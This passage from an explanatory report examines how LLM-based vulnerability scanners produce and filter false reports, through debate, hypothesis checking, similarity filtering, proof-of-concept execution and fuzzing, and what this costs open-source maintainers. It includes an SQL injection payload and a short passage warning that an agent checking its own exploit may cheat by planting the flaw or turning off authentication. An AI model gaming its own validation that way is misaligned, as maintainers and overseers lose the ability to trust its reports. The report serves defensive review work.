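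*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) ran that comparison on general reasoning questions. It had three small models debate for three rounds and compared the result with a majority vote over nine independent answers, which takes about the same amount of compute. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of the test sets. It had no advantage over the vote, which was 2.3 points better on one test set of common-sense questions. Most of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. This fits the results for VulTrial, where additional rounds did not help GPT-4o.

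Two other studies also found little or no advantage for debate over simpler methods. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was only slightly better than voting on average. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that revised their own answers in isolation did at least as well on hard exam questions as copies of the same model that debated one another. Some debating agents gave up correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning.

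Some evidence does favor debate. *RedDebate* (2025), which aims to make chatbot answers safer, found that a three-turn debate beat self-criticism even when both could write the same amount of text. Debate also seems to work better when the models differ. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. None of these four studies tests security review, so it is unclear whether debate is worth the extra computation there. Voting and debate are both weak when every agent's input lacks the code that would settle the question.

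### Testing the assumptions behind a report

VulAgent, the system of Wang, Li and colleagues, tries to find out which facts a report depends on before asking whether it is correct. It works in four stages:

1. Several agents inspect a function, each for one kind of problem, such as memory errors, file permissions or missing login checks. Three general agents always run, and a dispatcher adds others according to what the code does. Another agent merges overlapping reports. At this stage VulAgent accepts many false reports so as to miss little.
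2. For each report, a planner writes a hypothesis. This consists of the conditions that the vulnerability needs, such as "the input can be longer than the buffer", and a path by which an attacker's data could reach the dangerous operation. The planner must note any guards on the path but may not drop the report because of them.
3. A checker takes the conditions one at a time and looks for evidence in the surrounding code, which the static analysis tool Joern collects. It labels each condition plausible, contradicted or unknown. If the code contradicts a condition that the path needs, VulAgent rejects the report.
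4. A final checker examines the path. It rejects the report if protections block every route to the dangerous operation, and keeps it if the evidence is unclear.

For `find_orders`, one condition would be that `customer_id` can contain arbitrary text. A checker given the calling page, which contains `int`, can mark this condition as contradicted. VulAgent improves on a general request to "double-check this" because the condition identifies which code the checker should look for.

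The published example of the third stage shows how such a check could also reject a true report. Function C copies text into a buffer, and Functions A and B both call it. Function A returns early if the text is longer than 256 characters, so the checker treats the condition "input is too long" as contradicted. But the example doesn't include what Function B does. If B passes text of any length, the report is true despite A's length check.

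#### The ablation

To test the checking stages separately, Wang, Li and colleagues gave three methods the true weakness type and the same surrounding code. One method was a direct question to the model, another was VulTrial's debate, and the last was VulAgent's checks. The test used a hand-checked dataset called SVEN, and the published percentages correspond to 83 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. The table converts them to counts:

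| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged | Patched versions flagged | Precision | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 61 | 41 | 59.8% | 30 |
| VulTrial's debate | 48 | 33 | 59.3% | 21 |
| VulAgent's checks | 36 | 17 | 67.9% | 20 |

The debate removed about a fifth of the false reports and about a fifth of the true ones, so precision did not improve. VulAgent's checks did improve precision. They cut false reports by 59%, from 49.4% of patched functions to 20.5%, but also cut true reports by 41%. Overall accuracy barely changed, which supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the checks control false reports without materially sacrificing correctness. However, VulAgent missed 47 of the 83 vulnerabilities, while asking the model directly missed 22.

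This test is easier than a real review because it tells the model which weakness to look for. Without that help, VulAgent with GPT-4o flagged 55.4% of SVEN's patched functions, compared with 95.2% for VulTrial. On PrimeVul, VulAgent flagged 36.7% and VulTrial 52.6%. VulAgent made nearly nine model calls per function on average, and Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a vote among nine independent answers.

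#### What the surrounding code adds

VulAgent performs better when it has the surrounding code. On SVEN, including that code lowered the share of patched functions flagged as vulnerable from 60.0% to 55.4% and raised the share of correct pairs from 20.5% to 26.5%. The gain is modest, probably because the added material was limited to things like the project's name, its libraries and related functions in the same file.

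The remaining false reports were concentrated in certain vulnerability types. For SQL injection, VulAgent caught every vulnerable function in SVEN but also flagged 80% of the safe ones. Wang and colleagues explain that a query built by joining strings always looks dangerous, and that the code that makes it safe is often elsewhere in the project. For null pointers in PrimeVul, where a nearby check often shows whether the code is safe, VulAgent flagged only 26% of safe functions.

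Some false reports can be refuted by reading only the flagged function. In the network library libevent, VulTrial reported five vulnerabilities in the function `search_make_new`, all of them false. One was for a null pointer, but the function checks that pointer before using it. Another was for a buffer overflow, but the function counts every part of the text when it calculates the buffer's size. VulAgent rejected all such reports. Only the claim that an attacker controls the function's internal list required evidence from outside the function.

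### Comparing a report with similar code

A model that misinterprets a project tends to report the same false problem wherever similar code occurs. *Antaeus* uses this repetition to remove false reports. It looks for missing access checks and leaks of sensitive information in C and C++ projects. These bugs often violate the project's own conventions.

One of its examples comes from libvirt, a tool for managing virtual machines (CVE-2020-10701). A function that sets a timeout did not reject users with read-only access, so they could set the timeout to zero and disrupt the service. Nothing in the function itself looks wrong, but comparable libvirt functions do reject these users, which is evidence that the check is missing.

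For each dangerous operation, the model lists the conditions that would make it safe and marks those that the code does not meet. Suppose it complains that an operation lacks a permission check. The comparison then works as follows:

1. A small model for code turns every dangerous operation into a list of numbers, and the system selects the operations whose numbers are most similar to those of the reported one.
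2. A small model for text does the same with the unmet conditions, which shows whether the model made a similar complaint about those operations.
3. The system calculates the share of similar operations that drew the same complaint. If there are 12 similar operations and nine drew it, the share is 75%.
4. If there are enough similar operations and the share is high enough, the system discards the complaint. Otherwise it keeps it.

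The comparison needs no further calls to a large language model. The similarity cut-offs depend on the project, because some projects contain many more near-identical functions than others.

*Antaeus* tested the system on 35 repositories, each with one known vulnerability. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 4.7 and, for comparison, those of the same model working in other ways:

| Setup | Known vulnerabilities found (of 35) | False reports |
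|---|---|---|
| One function at a time | 9 | 2,009 |
| Agent searching freely | 5 | 410 |
| Agent with Antaeus's list of important functions | 13 | 1,060 |
| Antaeus before the comparison | 20 | 2,309 |
| Antaeus after the comparison | 20 | 1,732 |

The comparison removed a quarter of the false reports, leaving 1,732, and lost none of the 20 detections. Precision rose only from 0.9% to about 1.1%. The true figure for a single run is probably a little lower, because a vulnerability counted as found if any of three runs found it, while the false reports are an average per run. However, some reports counted as false may describe real vulnerabilities that nobody has recorded, which would raise precision. With GPT-5.4, the comparison cut false reports from 4,920 to 3,606 and kept all 14 detections.

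Most of Antaeus's advantage in detection came from context. Without the callees, constants and type definitions around each function, it found 13 vulnerabilities instead of 20. Without the project summary, which describes the project's users, protected resources and interfaces, it found 11. With GPT-5.4, the same removals reduced detections from 14 to 9 and 8, respectively. Antaeus detected the libvirt flaw only with the project summary. These tests counted only detections, so they do not show whether the context also prevented false reports.

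#### When the norm is the bug

The comparison treats a complaint that applies everywhere as a misunderstanding, so it is more likely to discard a real vulnerability the more widespread that vulnerability is. This treatment works well for CodeQL's 4,827 warnings about the multimedia project gpac, which all came from one convention that the tool did not account for. But suppose the online shop has 30 functions like `find_orders`, and every page passes text from visitors straight to them. A model that correctly reports all 30 would produce the same pattern as one that is wrong about all 30, and the comparison would discard the reports.

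The test of Antaeus was unlikely to reveal this problem because it counted every report as false unless it matched the one known vulnerability in the repository. With Opus 4.7, the comparison removed 577 reports. If some of them described a real flaw repeated across a project, they still counted as false reports successfully removed. The comparison lost none of the 20 detections of known vulnerabilities, but a sample that small is also consistent with a filter that discards up to about 14% of real vulnerabilities in the long run.

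It would be safer to use the same comparison to group repeated complaints and have someone check one of them. In gpac, reading the functions that supposedly return null would have settled thousands of warnings. In the shop, reading one page would show that visitors' text reaches the database unchecked, and the group would become one urgent report covering 30 functions. The other 29 would still need checking, because one might call `int` where the rest do not.

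## Running code to confirm a report before a maintainer sees it

Sending one hostile request to the shop's page would show whether visitors' text reaches the database, even if nobody had read the page's code. A prompt contains only the code that someone thought to include, while the running program contains every caller, guard and library on the path, so a call to `int` takes effect even if the reviewer missed it.

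### From a report to a proof of concept

A *proof of concept* is an input or program that triggers the claimed vulnerability when someone runs it. Confirming a report this way takes five steps:

1. Build the project at the reviewed version, in an isolated environment such as a container, with the settings that its users normally have.
2. Write the proof of concept. For `find_orders`, this is a customer number with an SQL condition attached: `7 OR 1=1`.
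3. Deliver it through a real *entry point*, a place where outsiders can send data to the program. In the shop this is the orders page. In an image converter it would be an image file.
4. Look for an effect that the vulnerability would cause and that nothing else would. Other customers' orders count as evidence. An error page does not, because a shop that calls `int` on the value also produces one.
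5. Repair the flaw and try again. The effect should disappear.

These steps give a different result in each of the three repositories that contain `find_orders`. The request returns everyone's orders in the shop that passes the value on unchanged, and fails in the shop that calls `int`. In the repository where nothing calls the function, there is no page to send a request to.

Some systems automate these steps. *OpenAnt* (2026) generates an environment for each attack, runs the attack in a sandboxed container and then discards the environment. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Microsoft's scanner, codenamed MDASH, has an extension for the Windows logging system CLFS that turns suspected flaws into log files meant to trigger them. These files are a good test because CLFS reads them through the same code that would read an attacker's file.

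#### Judging whether the attack worked

An agent's own statement that its attack succeeded is weak evidence, so a separate program should check it. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, gives an example for SQL injection. The agent must supply two web requests, one that makes the database wait one second and another that makes it wait five. The checking program sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time. A slow server could delay either request, but it is unlikely to add four seconds to the five-second one every time.

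A check like this can also reject real vulnerabilities. It relies on the database command `SLEEP`, which SQLite lacks, so an agent attacking a shop that uses SQLite would have to create the delay another way.

Dolan-Gavitt describes the same trade-off for flaws that let an attacker read files. A lenient check requires a request that returns `/etc/passwd`, a standard file on Unix-like systems. This allows more false reports, perhaps because a page can display text that looks like the file without reading it. A strict check requires a script that can fetch any file by name, but it misses more real flaws because some expose only certain files.

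The check must also be hard to cheat. Dolan-Gavitt warns that "cheating is easier than finding" a new vulnerability. An agent that can edit the project might add the flaw itself or turn off the login that would have blocked the attack. It is safer to run the final test on a fresh copy of the project that the agent has never been able to change.

#### Before and after a repair

Running the proof of concept on both the vulnerable version and a repaired one helps show that it triggers the reported flaw and not some other problem. A new vulnerability has no official fix yet, so the reporter has to write one.

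A poor fix can pass this test. If a developer makes the orders page reject any text containing "OR", the request with `7 OR 1=1` stops working, but an attacker can still inject other SQL. The proof of concept works before the change and fails after it, even though the vulnerability remains.

*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), collects evidence on how often AI-written fixes fall short. In one set of 3,067 patches, 86% blocked the supplied exploit, but according to the review that reported this figure, it greatly overstates the share of full repairs. A stricter benchmark, PatchBench, checks that a patch removes the vulnerability and leaves the program working. The best agent tested on it solved 59% of the tasks. The two tests use different vulnerabilities, so the difference between 86% and 59% does not measure how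 many patches only block the supplied exploit.

### Which weaknesses execution can confirm

Execution works best when a vulnerability has an effect that a program can recognise. The table compares five types of weakness.

| Weakness | Effect to look for | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | An invalid read or write, which tools such as AddressSanitizer detect | Whether a real caller can supply the input |
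| Injection | A controlled delay, or data that the attacker should not receive | Whether the live system blocks the request |
| Missing access rule | A user completes an action | Whether the project meant to allow it |
| Unsafe configuration | An attack works on the test server | Whether the live server has the same settings |
| Race | Two operations interfere with each other | Whether more attempts would have succeeded |

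Flaws in access rules are hard to confirm by running code, as the libvirt case shows. A test could confirm that a read-only user can change the timeout, but not that the user shouldn't be able to. The evidence for that is in comparable functions. GitHub Security Lab also uses AI to look for authorisation flaws, and a researcher checks every report (Zorz, 2026, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*).

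Configuring a test server is difficult because it may lack the protections of the real one. Semgrep's *Through a Scanner Falsely* discusses an AI report of a critical flaw in how a program handled the `Host` header, the part of a web request that names the site. Semgrep agrees that the program should check this value, but argues that a weakness is not urgent if surrounding layers protect the system. A test that sent requests directly to the program would bypass those layers and make the flaw look more serious than it was.

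A *race* is a flaw that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, so one failed attempt to trigger it is weak evidence that the report is false. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the race, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts will all fail. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 attempts.

#### Real vulnerabilities without a proof

Even when running code can confirm a flaw, an agent may fail to write a working proof of concept. The CyberGym benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce 1,507 real vulnerabilities from projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. MDASH scored 88.45%, the top result at the time, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. It failed to reproduce the other 174 or so, all of which were known to exist. At this success rate, a team that discarded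 every report without a working proof would lose about one real vulnerability in nine, and probably more among flaws that nobody has reproduced before.

Requiring a complete exploit would be stricter still. A proof of concept may only crash a program, whereas an exploit gives the attacker something useful, such as control of the computer. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes a project in which 59 reports by Microsoft's FORGE Lab led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE numbers. The lab demonstrated only eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. If it had waited for such an exploit before reporting each bug, most of the 38 fixes would probably have been delayed.

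### When the crash is real and the vulnerability is not

Running code can reproduce the original mistake if the test skips the real entry point. Here are two tests for the shop:

```python
# Calls the function directly
find_orders(db, "7 OR 1=1")

# Sends a request to the orders page
client.get("/orders", query_string={"customer": "7 OR 1=1"})
```

In the shop that calls `int`, the first test returns everyone's orders and the second fails. The first test seems to prove an SQL injection, but it works only because it supplies text that the page would never pass on. The model built its false assumption about the caller into the test, so running the test doesn't check that assumption.

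Comparing versions does not expose this mistake. If a developer adds another call to `int` inside `find_orders`, the direct test stops working, just as it would after a real flaw was fixed.

The same problem affects *fuzzing*, which feeds a program many varied inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing a single function requires a *harness*, a small program that passes the inputs to it. Models can help write one. *AI-powered fuzzing with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent* (Morales, 2026) presents one AI workflow for fuzzing. A model that writes a harness has to choose realistic arguments, so it needs the same facts about callers as a model that reviews the function.

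The message function `enl_ipc_get` shows how this can go wrong. It expects pieces of at least 12 bytes, and its callers always supply them. A careless harness might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    enl_ipc_get((const char *)data);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer chooses both the data and its size. If it supplies three bytes, the function reads past the end of them, and AddressSanitizer reports an invalid read inside the project's own code. The memory error is real, but no caller in the project can cause it. The crash log therefore appears to support the same false claim that GPT-4o made about the length of `msg_data`.

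Skipping inputs shorter than 12 bytes would prevent the false crash, but a harness can also be too restrictive. The real vulnerability in the original function involved messages over 64 KB. If a model-written harness capped messages at 10,000 characters without evidence for that limit, the fuzzer could not find it.

A crash log usually lists the functions that were running. If it shows that the test harness called the crashing function directly, someone still has to show that outside data can reach that function in the same form. The best way to do this is to turn the crashing input into a request or file and send it to the complete program. If this doesn't reproduce the crash, the reporter can describe the problem as latent.

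Libraries need a different rule, because their public functions are entry points for other people's programs. A crash in a public function matters if the documentation allows the arguments that caused it. If the documentation says that a pointer must not be null, a harness that passes null misuses the library. When the documentation doesn't cover the case, only the maintainers can say what they intended.

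### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft described a pilot that checked AI findings before sending them to open-source maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, write that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

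商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the stages:

1. Microsoft's model MAI Cyber scanned the projects.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicate findings.
3. Seven researchers from FORGE Lab checked by hand that the remaining problems were real and worked out how to fix them. This took an average of about two days per project.
4. The team sent its reports privately to the maintainers.

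By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in official releases.

Fewer than one raw finding in 20 became a report, but the rest were not necessarily all false, because the team removed duplicates and may also have dropped real bugs that were too minor to report. The precision of the final reports is also uncertain. If every fixed report was true, precision was at least 56%, but the other 44 reports could be awaiting attention, disputed or wrong.

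In an earlier test of MDASH, Microsoft planted 21 vulnerabilities in a private driver, and the scanner found all of them without a false positive. This suggested that little manual checking would be necessary, but a test on one driver is limited evidence of how many false reports the scanner makes on large projects with unfamiliar conventions. iTnews notes that Microsoft did not publish the scanner's overall false positive rate, or how many candidate findings preceded the 16 Windows vulnerabilities it announced.

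The pilot's results also can't isolate the value of running code from that of the rest of the process. InfoQ (2026) describes MDASH as having separate agents for scanning, debate, validation, removing duplicates and exploitation. The pilot added both experienced researchers and suggested fixes, and it had no comparison group that received the same findings without these additions.

The maintainers' answers show why the suggested fixes mattered. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix, and that the pilot's reports made this much faster. At the old pace, just reading 2,000 unfiltered findings would take at least 1,000 hours.

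All six projects receive support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, so they may be better prepared for security reports than most volunteer projects.

### What false reports cost maintainers

Many projects have to do this checking themselves. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) describes record use of GitHub's private channel for vulnerability reports. According to *「GitHub」への非公開脆弱性報告が急増、トリアージが追いつかず* (窓の杜, 2026), a Japanese news report on the same data, submissions in 2026 had reached 8.4 times the previous year's level by August, and more than 40,000 reports, or 37.6% of the total, were still waiting for a response. These figures measure workload rather than the accuracy of the reports, since a waiting report may be true.

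The mix of good and bad AI-assisted reports can change quickly, as it did for the download tool curl. After an AI-generated report of a fake vulnerability, the project began requiring people to disclose any use of AI (Socket, *OSS maintainers demand ability to block Copilot generated issues and PRs*). In 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the project as overwhelmed by poor AI reports. By April 2026, he said that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving more and more good reports, almost all made with AI's help (both quoted in Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

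Better models probably explain part of this change. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers' main problem had shifted from poor reports to the number of relevant ones. He dated the shift to spring 2026, when AI companies began giving selected users access to models with stronger security skills. But one project's experience doesn't show that false reports have become rare everywhere. In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

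True reports also take time. Neil (2026), a maintainer, describes delaying new features and releases to verify and fix exploitable problems in code that nobody had looked at for years. False reports add to the same queue, and HeroDevs points out that a maintainer can't tell which reports are true until someone has verified them.

In an October 2026 Linux Foundation survey, 234 open-source contributors and maintainers estimated that about one in four proposed code changes was low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and burnout was the maintainers' greatest worry. These results are often relevant to discussions of maintainers' workload, but the survey didn't measure false vulnerability reports, and its "low-quality or AI-generated" category can include good work.

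#### Missing context, carelessness and invention

Complaints about "AI slop" often combine problems that have different causes:

- Missing context. The report describes real code accurately, but a caller, callee or setting elsewhere removes the danger. The false memory leak in `create_cache` is an example.
- Carelessness. Someone forwards a model's output without reading it closely or trying the proof of concept.
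- Invention. The report relies on a function, crash or attack that does not exist.

A report can belong to more than one group. If a person submits the false report about `create_cache` without opening its caller, the model lacked context and the person was careless.

The difference matters when a project chooses a remedy, because requiring people to disclose their use of AI may discourage careless submissions but doesn't supply the caller missing from the model's context. Socket adds that the telecoms company Swisscom also expects people to validate their claims before submitting them to its bug bounty. Running a proof of concept through a real entry point can expose all three problems, if execution can test for the weakness.

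A rule like this moves the first check from the maintainer to the reporter, but the maintainer still has to decide whether to trust the result. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer and open-source maintainer, argues that outside researchers can't contribute much to sorting reports unless the maintainers already trust them. Without that trust, Valsorda writes, reading a security inbox is about as informative as reading a model's raw output. Maintainers can rely less on trust when a report is quick to check.

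### What a checkable report contains

OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) advises researchers to follow each project's reporting rules, provide a proof of concept privately and suggest a patch where possible. To guard against missing context, a report should also show which surrounding code the reviewer examined. For the shop that passes visitors' text on unchanged, it could contain the following:

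| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | The exact commit, with the default configuration |
| Entry point | The `customer` parameter of the `/orders` page, which any visitor can open |
| Path | `orders_page` passes the value to `find_orders`, which pastes it into a query and sends it to `db.execute` |
| Guards examined | None of these three functions checks or converts the value, and the web framework passes it on as text |
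| Proof | A request for customer `7` returns three orders, and `7 OR 1=1` returns all 212. After adding `int` to the page, the second request fails |
| Assumptions left open | The test did not include the proxy server in front of the live shop, which might block the request |

The path and the list of guards give the maintainer specific claims to dispute. If the project has a filter that cleans every request before `orders_page` receives it, the maintainer can see from the list that the reviewer missed it. If the report only made a general statement such as "no validation exists", the maintainer would have to search the whole program.

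The assumptions also affect how urgent the report is. If the proxy blocks the request, the code still needs fixing, but visitors to the live shop may not be able to attack it. The reporter should state this uncertainty rather than give only a severity score.

Some reports cannot include decisive proof. For a missing access rule like the one in libvirt, the reporter can run the code to show that the action succeeds, and list the comparable functions that reject read-only users. The only open question is then whether the exception is deliberate, which the reporter can ask the maintainer.
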